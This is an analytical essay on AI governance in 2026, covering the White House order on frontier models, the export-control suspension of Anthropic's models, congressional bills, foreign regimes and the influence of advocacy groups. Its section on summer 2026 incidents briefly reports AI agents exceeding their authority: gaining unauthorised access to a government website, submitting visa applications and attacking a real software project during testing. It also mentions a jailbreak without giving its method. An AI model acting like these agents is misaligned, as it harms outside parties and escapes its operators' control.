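In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations because the model was skilled at hacking. Although nobody had been hurt, the announcement worried senior officials. According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took his concerns about the financial system to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who was receptive.

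The White House drafted an order that would have given the government 90 days to examine a powerful new model. Trump set it aside in May, saying it might stifle innovation. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), David Sacks, who had stepped down as White House AI adviser in March, reportedly helped stop the draft and dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days. Trump signed the 30-day version on 2 June.

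The text, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a procedure in three stages:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
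3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can repair their systems early.

Companies take part voluntarily. The order also says that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model.

It covers less than Biden's order did in one important respect. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a wider shift from AI safety, such as making models behave according to human values, towards AI security. It also warns that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers stay out or if 30 days is too short to find the problems.

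The government's capacity was another weakness. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the agencies responsible for the new test, had lost a third of its staff since Trump took office, and the White House wanted to cut the agency's budget by a further $700 million. Agencies had to pay for their new tasks from existing funds.

Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argued that the order created a framework for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (8 June 2026) was more suspicious, pointing out that the 30 days run until a model's release to trusted partners, not to the public, and that the order doesn't limit how long the partners may keep the model to themselves. A few large companies and the White House could therefore control access to the best AI indefinitely.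 The essay also acknowledged that the order might come to nothing, as many of Trump's initiatives had.

### Nineteen days without Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a general-use version of its more restricted model, Mythos 5. Three days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were.

The department used export controls, which normally keep foreigners from getting weapons and sensitive technology. Under American law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, so the ban covered some of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

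Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards. In the demonstration the company reviewed, the technique had uncovered a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. RANE (2026), a political risk analysis company, gives a more alarming account, in which Amazon had reported a jailbreak to the administration and the White House feared that China might gain access to Mythos 5. The government has not published evidence showing which account is more accurate.

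Anthropic said it had tested Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch with the American government, the British government's AI Security Institute and private organisations, for thousands of hours in total. One part of the American government had therefore helped test the model before another part ordered it off the market. Anthropic complied, but objected that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases, because none could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

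On 30 June the company announced that the department had lifted the controls (quoted in Willison, 2026). Customers began to get the models back on 1 July.

### Why analysts call it licensing

No American law requires a company to get a licence before it releases an AI model, but OpenAI soon behaved as if one did.

On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had planned to open the model to everybody, but at the government's request it gave access only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to release the model generally as fast as it could. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

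Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took OpenAI's delay as evidence that officials were not just singling out Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the Defense Department. The Center for American Progress similarly argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, even though no single step created one, because a company that has watched the government remove a competitor's product is unlikely to feel free to refuse a request. *What Should Be Done* (FAI, 2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had also described the June order as involuntary licensing from the start.

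FAI's main complaint is that nobody, including the officials who grant approval, knows what a company must do to get it. An airline can read the safety rules before it applies for a certificate, but an AI developer had to guess the requirements or ask whichever official had influence at the time. Axios reported that Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross were involved, and that Bessent and Cairncross disagreed over who should lead. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some people in the industry wished for a return to regulation like Biden's.

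The promised framework could have cleared this up. Three days before it was due, Hess (2026) noted in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still unclear which models it would cover and whether it would really be voluntary. The administration reportedly finished it in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who had seen it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to the British institute, which tests American models before their release.

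Some secrecy makes sense, because a published hacking test would show developers exactly what to train for and might show attackers what to try. But officials could keep the test questions secret and still publish the procedure, the deadlines and the grounds for refusing a release.

### The legal objections

A mandatory licence would need authority from Congress, and the June order cites no statute that provides it. Just Security predicted that the courts would quickly block a permit system without such a statute. Four days later the Commerce Department avoided that problem by issuing a directive under export-control law. That law gives it real powers over foreign access to technology, but the directive in effect recalled a product from American customers as well. The law also exempts most such decisions from the usual court review of agency actions, so a company has few ways to challenge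 one.

The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects to one person having that power in secret. For example, an administration could let its own party's campaign use a new model before an election and keep it from the other party, or delay one company's release to help a rival.

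Worries about favouritism had some basis. In February 2026 the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge concluded that the label was an unconstitutional abuse of power. Allies of the administration deny that this dispute had anything to do with the June directive. They may be right, but without a published standard, outsiders can't check whether officials treated Anthropic as they would have treated any other company.

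Free speech protections also make AI harder to regulate in the United States, because courts there are especially wary of laws that require permission to publish. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but advises Congress to include speech protections in any licensing law regardless. The problem is greatest for open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating them.

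### The incidents of summer 2026

The government had acted in June because of what Mythos might do. Over the summer, people learned of actual incidents involving AI systems. In June an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website for health insurance statistics. An Anthropic model submitted visa applications while being tested. In July Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project while the British AI Security Institute was testing it with internet access and without its usual safeguards against hacking. The institute said no harm resulted.

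These cases seem to have done little damage, but they alarmed people because the systems had acted against real targets outside the companies and institutions running them. That is different from a criminal using AI to attack a hospital.

Public disclosure was uneven. The British institute published an investigation of its own test in October. Whistleblowers provided some of what people knew about events inside the companies. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, published by the campaign group ARI (2026), dozens of organisations complained that AI companies had not been fully open about cases in which they lost control of unreleased models. No federal law required the companies to be fully open about such cases.

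Governments responded quickly, but mostly with nonbinding measures. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball took September's voluntary White House Accord to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

Australia went further on 10 November, when its government announced mandatory rules for frontier developers (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*). The rules would create a dedicated regulator and require companies to report incidents rapidly and have their models independently evaluated. This is a clear example of a government responding to a small accident, and it took about five months. But the rules were still only a plan. The government expected to have legislation in early 2027 and had not yet set the penalties.

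### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a federal task force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its three other leaders are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office. It reports to Trump and Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump told it to keep America ahead in AI and to protect Americans, and these goals will conflict whenever safety requires a delay.

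The group adopted its charter on 15 October, giving it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the group asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and the control of AI models. The study's scope is much broader than the June order's and includes both main routes to catastrophe, misuse and loss of control.

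One of the leaders is building a system for companies to report hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems to the government. The group warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but it did not say what would happen to a company that failed. It did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting. After the Accord gained deadlines in December, Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still described it as nonbinding.

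The US government wants frontier companies to report incidents, much as Biden's order required them to report their safety tests. After the events of June, the request carries an implied threat, but it creates no clear legal duty.

### Congress

Only Congress can replace this arrangement with a proper law, and by early December 2026 it had not passed one on frontier AI. It had passed narrower measures, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025, which requires online platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones.

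*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the floor of the House of Representatives. In the Senate, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

Senate leaders were also negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would require companies to design their most advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophe, and would let the government block a release. A company could challenge the decision in federal court, which would address one of the main objections to what happened in June. But the bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety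 tests and had not published a text.

By 4 December there were three stronger proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

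| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Senator Schiff | Representative Trahan |
| Republican support | One sponsor | None yet | None on the revised version |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main control | Models must meet government safety standards | Every advanced model needs approval before release | The government can block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards |

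The MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's current practice into law. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the most ambitious. It would cover models that companies use only internally and make developers liable when a model harms outsiders by doing something it wasn't meant to do. It would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve and require people to oversee the work, which could stop a company from handing all its AI research to AI.

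The other two bills rely on independent testing, but Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Government evaluators would face the same difficulty, though they would not depend on the companies for their fees.

The SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness is its timing. The government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the act passed, but most of the other measures would take effect 18 months later. Even if Congress had passed the draft on 4 December 2026, those measures would not have begun until June 2028. If superintelligence arrived within a year, as Christiano fears, the emergency orders could be the only part of the law in force.

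Passing these bills will take longer, because unfinished bills expire when a new Congress meets in January 2027 and the sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats, who sponsored most of these proposals, will then control Congress, but they will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

### Europe, China and the security institutes

The European Union has the most complete binding law on AI. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, mainly to regulate particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, legislators added rules for general-purpose models. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.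 The Commission can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue.

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The European Union was already drafting the law when ChatGPT came out, but it could not penalize a frontier developer for breaking it until more than three and a half years later.

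The rules for high-risk uses apply later still. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them by 12 to 16 months, to December 2027 and August 2028. Some had been due to apply on 2 August 2026. The delay did not affect the main duties for frontier models, so it matters more for uses such as screening job applicants than for catastrophic risks such as a pandemic. Legislators can weaken or delay a rule after passing it, as they did here, so the date in a statute is not a reliable guide to when the rule will apply.

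China moved faster, but on different risks. Its rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared. Companies must register many public chatbots with the authorities and pass a security assessment before release, and since September 2025 they have had to label AI-generated content. These rules are binding, but they mostly control what the public reads. China's official AI safety framework discusses people losing control of AI, but it is guidance without penalties. Because China already approves chatbots before release, it could add tests for catastrophic risks more easily than the United States could, though it is unclear whether it wants to slow its own companies.

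Britain has focused on building expertise. The government created its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute tests leading models, often before release, and publishes research on their dangers, but it can't force a company to hand over a model or delay a release. Other governments, including Germany's, have taken up the idea. Such institutes can supply the evidence for a law, and they will be much more useful once a law requires someone to act on their findings.

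### Driven by events, or unprepared for them?

| Measure | What prompted it | Binding on companies? | Covers catastrophic risk? | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI rules, 2023 | Spread of chatbots | Yes | Barely; mostly content | August 2023 |
| Biden's order, 2023 | Progress of language models, and campaigning | Yes, reporting duties | Yes | October 2023 to January 2025 |
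| EU AI Act, 2024 | Planned before ChatGPT, then extended | Yes | Yes, for the largest models | Frontier duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Veto of an earlier bill, expert report | Yes | Yes | January 2026 |
| Order against state laws, December 2025 | State AI laws | No, it instructs agencies | No | December 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Concern about frontier models | Yes | Yes | January 2027 |
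| June order, 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | No | Hacking only | Framework reportedly finished in August, unpublished |
| Directive on Fable and Mythos, 2026 | A reported jailbreak | Yes | Hacking only, as far as is known | 12 to 30 June |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, 2026 | A government request | Not formally | Unclear | 26 June to about 8 July |
| Super Intelligence Force, 2026 | The summer's incidents and the Accord | No | Yes, as a subject of study | Report period ends February 2027 |
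| Australia's planned rules, 2026 | An OpenAI agent's intrusion | They will be | Probably | Legislation expected in early 2027 |
| SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills, 2026 | Mythos and the incidents | They would be | Yes | Not passed |

Someone who expects governance by default can point to how quickly the White House changed its policy. In December 2025 it was trying to get rid of state AI laws, and six months later it was deciding which models Americans could use. It made this change even though the president disliked regulation, his former AI adviser opposed the first draft and the industry stood to lose money. It also acted before anyone had been seriously hurt, whereas Congress allowed steamboat explosions to continue for two decades. If even this administration responded to a visible danger, most governments probably would.

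Someone who doubts that AI governance will emerge by default can point to flaws in the government's response. The Commerce Department pulled a model that was already on public sale, before the government had built the test meant to identify dangerous models. It apparently acted on a tip from another company. Its officials disagreed about who was in charge, and the rules they eventually wrote are secret.

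The episode also depended on Anthropic, which announced what Mythos could do and held it back. If a company had discovered the same abilities and said nothing, Washington might have had no reason to act until somebody used them. In Muehlhauser's argument for hope, the signal was supposed to come from the technology itself, but in this case it came from a company that chose to send it.

Events made a reluctant government intervene, so some governance now exists, which supports the view that it emerges by default. But it isn't yet adequate to catastrophic risk, which supports the case for deliberate intervention. The only part with legal force was a temporary order about hacking. It is harder to judge whether governance has been timely. Export controls took effect within hours, faster than any statute could, but officials had no agreed way to decide when to use them.

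The EU, California and New York passed the table's durable laws on catastrophic risk before Mythos existed and before the incidents of 2026. Those events have so far led to an unpublished framework, a task force and several bills in Washington. The Commerce Department lifted its order after 18 days, and a later administration could drop the framework just as easily, perhaps without the public noticing.

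## How much of AI governance came from deliberate effort

People campaigned for the European, Californian and New York laws on catastrophic risk, but that doesn't prove the campaigns mattered, because the laws might have passed anyway.

To judge an effort, one has to estimate what would have happened without it. Suppose a bill has a 70% chance of passing with a campaign behind it and a 50% chance without one. The campaign raises the bill's chances by 20 percentage points whether or not the bill passes, though people will judge the campaign by the outcome. A campaign can also make a measure pass sooner or change what is in it, and with AI these effects may matter more than whether some measure passes at all.

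### How to tell whether an effort mattered

The most direct way to estimate the effect of deliberate effort is to trace who drafted a measure, who paid them and who argued for it. If a campaigner's wording ends up in a statute, the campaigner clearly shaped it. But tracing can't show that nobody else would have proposed something similar. The witnesses are also unreliable, because campaigners want to impress their donors, ministers like to credit their own judgement, and critics who suspect a hidden lobby have a reason to exaggerate its power.

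Timing can help separate rival causes. If a government changes its mind after a campaign starts and before anything else happens that could explain the change, the campaign probably deserves some credit. But with AI, the possible causes tend to occur close together. Within eleven weeks in the spring of 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and hundreds of experts compared the danger of AI to that of nuclear war.

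A third approach is to compare places or issues that had advocates with ones that had none. This comes closest to an experiment, but advocates choose to work where they expect to win, and the places also differ in other ways. China, for example, had few campaigners worried about extinction, and its binding rules barely address catastrophic risk. That is consistent with the idea that campaigners matter, but a government so concerned with what people read would probably have written much the same rules even with more campaigners.

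A measure's content can also be evidence of what prompted it. President Trump's order of June 2026 looks much more like a response to Claude Mythos than the work of campaigners. It covers only hacking, and campaigners, who had worried about biological weapons for years, would surely have included them.

### The British institute

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, the British government published a white paper on AI that mentioned existential risk only in passing, as unlikely. By November the government had set up an institute to test frontier models for catastrophic dangers.

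The change began with a taskforce that the government created in April. It had an initial budget of £100 million and was modelled on the unit that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines, according to the UK government's press release *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. TIME reports that Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who knew the heads of the leading AI companies personally, helped design it. At first, part of its purpose was to build up Britain's AI industry. Ian Hogarth, an investor who had warned in the *Financial Times* about a race to "God-like AI", took over as chair in June and emphasized safety more.

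Several people around the taskforce came from organisations that had worried about advanced AI for years. Three of the taskforce's first four partner organisations, including the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, had received money from donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, presented a paper on regulating frontier models to the prime minister's advisers. Hogarth said that Nitarshan Rajkumar, a young AI researcher in the civil service, did "an extraordinary amount to make the AI Safety Institute happen" (UKTN, *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service*, 2024).

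The companies had influence too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind briefed the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026). In May 2023 Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei visited Sunak in Downing Street. Sunak told The New York Times that the pace of development had surprised even them (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026).

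TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) adds that Sunak asked his visitors why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The declaration became public on 30 May, about a week after the meeting, so either Sunak had heard of it early or the two people who described the conversation misremembered it. The taskforce already existed, so the declaration can't have caused its creation, but it may have helped turn the taskforce towards catastrophic risk.

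The UK government's own explanation was the technology. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment". This explanation has some merit. Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk said at the time that groups like his had petitioned the government for years, and he doubted that they had become any better at it. But the relaxed white paper also came after ChatGPT, so the technology alone had not been enough.

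Without the campaigners and their allies, Britain would probably still have set up some kind of AI taskforce. A well-funded body testing for catastrophic risks before the end of 2023 seems much less likely, perhaps a one in five chance. This rough estimate treats the company heads as a separate influence, although all three had signed a statement that campaigners wrote. The institute also affected other countries. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, met government leaders in Australia in 2025, and Australia opened its own centre the next year.

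### California's second attempt

The origins of California's SB 53 are easier to trace. In February 2024, Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, an earlier, stricter bill that would have let the state sue developers whose models caused catastrophic harm. Its three official sponsors were the Center for AI Safety's political arm, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. A bill's sponsors in California usually help write it and find support for it.

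Google, Meta, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several Democratic members of Congress. The legislature passed it anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group, cites Altman as an example of how the industry had changed. In fifteen months, he went from telling Congress that regulation was "essential" to lobbying against a minor safety provision.

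Newsom then asked three academics to lead a study of how to regulate frontier models. One of them, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047. Wiener used the group's report to write SB 53. Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, joined by a new organisation, the Secure AI Project. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

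The campaigners therefore started the process and kept it going, but their opponents strongly influenced the result. SB 53 relies on companies' own safety plans, partly because an earlier, stronger version had failed.

State legislators regulate AI without much prompting, but they rarely address catastrophic risk. According to the National Conference of State Legislatures, all fifty states considered AI bills in 2025, and 38 of them adopted about a hundred measures. Most concerned matters such as deepfakes, chatbots and the government's own use of AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) listed frontier safety laws in only three states as of June 2026, California, New York and Illinois.

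Advocates may have picked the most promising states. California's legislators also have more reason to take an interest in AI, because most of the leading companies are based there. Even so, the chance that California would have passed a law like SB 53 by 2025 without the bill's sponsors seems to be around one in ten.

### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

Campaigners can claim less credit for the EU's AI Act, because the European Commission proposed it in 2021 for its own reasons. The proposal mostly didn't cover general-purpose systems. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with extreme risks, argued that year that this was a serious gap. The Future Society, another non-profit, also worked on the issue in Brussels.

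In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT, the French government proposed duties for general-purpose systems while it chaired the negotiations between member states, so governments were already discussing the subject when ChatGPT made it urgent. OpenAI had told European officials that its general-purpose systems should not automatically count as high-risk. In April 2023, more than fifty researchers and organisations asked the EU to cover these systems. Many of them were critical of the attention paid to extinction, but they wanted the same rule as people who worried about it.

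The hardest fight came in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties for the underlying models with codes of conduct. France and Germany each had a promising AI company to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The European Parliament refused, and negotiators agreed in December on light duties for most models and heavier ones for those that pose systemic risk.

The EU was already working on an AI law and ChatGPT was getting heavy press coverage, so some rules for general-purpose AI would very likely have been adopted without the campaigners. The separate tier for systemic risk is less certain, with maybe about a 50% chance. France's position also changed completely between 2022 and 2023, which suggests that how receptive a government seems at one moment can be a poor guide to its later position.

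### Open letters, jobs and grants

The statement that the company heads signed in 2023 was a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed it. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had called in an open letter for AI laboratories to pause training of the most powerful systems for at least six months, but no leading laboratory paused. The later statement asked much less of its signatories, and it was useful to officials mainly because the people building AI had agreed that the technology was dangerous.

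In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies also used a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to ask the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. Amodei called for a slowdown that September. The letter may have made it easier for him to do so, but that summer's security incidents may also have influenced him.

By November, campaigners were attacking Anthropic, a former ally. The Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. The statement is too recent to have had a measurable effect on policy.

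Experts inside government can influence policy more directly than letters can, because they can write it. Sunak's AI adviser, Henry de Zoete, led the work of setting up the institute, according to his biography on the UK government's website (*Henry De Zoete*), and he now directs it. Leung had previously worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and at OpenAI. In the United States, the Horizon Institute for Public Service uses money from Open Philanthropy to place technology fellows in Congress and federal agencies. Staff of the research organisation RAND helped draft President Biden's 2023 order.

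Some people who share the campaigners' concerns have criticized the practice. In 2023, Luke Kemp, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, questioned whether anyone could trust such groups to judge regulators fairly while the groups were sending their own staff to work for those regulators.

This work takes money. Open Philanthropy gave $55 million in 2019 to found Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and by 2023 it had given the Center for AI Safety about $5.2 million. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million on paper.

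Some groups think such donors have distorted the subject. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that organisations concerned with the distant future receive outsized resources because their ideas suit Silicon Valley's ambitions. The AI Now Institute complains that talk of extinction has often drawn attention away from harms that companies are already causing. If they are right, some of the campaigners' success came at the expense of other rules, and any estimate of their effect on AI governance should subtract that loss. The European example shows that the two camps can also help each other.

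### The money on the other side

Without the campaigners, the companies would still have lobbied legislators. Meta spent about $24 million lobbying the federal government on all subjects in 2024, and OpenAI increased its lobbying spending from $260,000 to $1.76 million in a year. Even a default outcome therefore depends partly on deliberate effort by people who want fewer rules.

In August 2025, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. NOTUS (2026) reports that Leading the Future and its affiliates, including non-profit groups, raised $125 million in the second half of that year. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) gives a much lower figure, $50.8 million, based on election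 filings. A rival network, Public First, appeared a few months after Leading the Future.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Large donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Dario Amodei, $1 million; Anthropic, $20 million to a related non-profit |
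| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | About $8.1 million against | About $15 million for |

The figures for the donations and the Bores race come mostly from Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, and Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Sledge notes that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending its money on elections.

Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, was running for Congress. He came second in June to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated him without electing an opponent of regulation. Bores told Pluribus News that the result showed a supposedly minor issue was at the forefront of politics (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026). By then, groups on the safety side had spent nearly $28 million on the year's elections, while groups that wanted fewer restrictions on the industry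 had spent $22 million (Fortune, 2026). The balance in lobbying may have been different.

Both networks backed many winners. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates that Leading the Future supported had won their primaries. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains why such figures mean little. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that AI donors copied, won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The counterfactual problem applies here too, because a committee can buy an impressive record by giving small sums to people who would have won anyway.

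Sledge calculated that by late October only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million for the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, and she lost. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Industry lobbying has achieved more outside elections. Its successes include the veto of SB 1047 and a weaker RAISE Act, though it failed to get a federal ban on state AI laws through Congress. Campaigners have also learned to influence legislation outside elections. In June 2026, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts helped publish a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. That week, according to Roll Call, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation began advertising against the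 idea in Massachusetts. Trahan's later FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in place. This sequence suggests that the pressure worked, but the AI incidents that summer, between the two bills, may also explain the change.

### Did public opinion do the work?

Perhaps politicians were simply following voters. An AP-NORC poll from October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities in both parties, and only 8% thought development was too slow. A Quinnipiac poll in September found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could one day threaten human survival.

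Voters acted on their dislike of AI in November. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that anger over data centres helped Democrats win, and Stan counts that voters rejected the centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. This anger probably explains the industry's poor results better than anything Public First did. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) had found that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

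But the anger of 2026 can't have caused laws that passed in 2024 and 2025. Public opinion explains the British institute even less well. After the Bletchley summit, Gill wrote in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* that voters were unlikely to notice Sunak's success. Public concern also hasn't been enough by itself to produce legislation. The Pew Research Center found in 2023 that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 38% a year earlier, and more than three years later Congress still had no frontier AI law.

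Public opinion seems to affect how safe legislators feel regulating AI, while specialists mostly decide what the regulation contains. People can tell a pollster they fear extinction and then vote based on their electricity bills. Stopping a data centre may slow the industry a little, but it doesn't test whether a model can help make a virus. Public and specialist influence are also hard to separate, because the jump in concern that Pew measured coincided with both ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023.

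### Can anyone act usefully decades ahead?

Some of the organisations behind these measures, such as MIRI, founded in 2000, started long before there was anything to regulate. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked for precedents for such early work, in which people tried to address a severe, new and complicated danger long in advance, with little scientific support and no chance to learn from mistakes.

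A researcher spent about half an hour on each of 20 leads and scored them from 0 to 10 on seven weighted criteria. Two criteria, how far ahead people acted and how little feedback they had, made up 30 of the 44 weighting points. None of the cases scored higher than the 7.2 for Leó Szilárd's efforts on nuclear weapons, which earlier research had identified. Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning about antibiotic resistance scored 7.1, the Non-Proliferation Treaty 6.1, and the Asilomar conference 5.7. Six cases seemed worth a closer look, but none was a clear example.

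AI Impacts' scores are subjective and have wide ranges. A brief search that finds no clear example can't show that such efforts fail, since few people may have tried. The more interesting finding is that even people who seemed to be preparing without feedback usually had something to learn from. For example, people preparing for a disaster like Hurricane Katrina could study earlier hurricanes.

AI Impacts offers two interpretations. Feedback may be common, so people working on AI risk should expect some too, or AI may be a rare exception because people might not recover from the first serious failure of control. Events since 2020 support the first interpretation for dangers such as hacking, where researchers have incidents to study. They provide much less evidence about systems that people could not switch off.

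The survey gives anyone deciding whether to start work decades ahead a reason not to expect too much from detailed plans. The early AI groups produced almost no binding rules before 2023, but they did produce a supply of people who had already thought about the problem when governments suddenly wanted to hire them.

### Is the problem still neglected?

Many of those people chose this work because so few others were doing it. Early contributors can take the most valuable tasks, so each new person usually adds less than the one before. If total progress grows with the logarithm of the number of people, *N*, one more person adds roughly 1/*N*. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated in 2022 that about 400 people worldwide worked directly on reducing existential risks from AI. If there were now 4,000, for example, a newcomer would contribute a tenth as much as in 2022.

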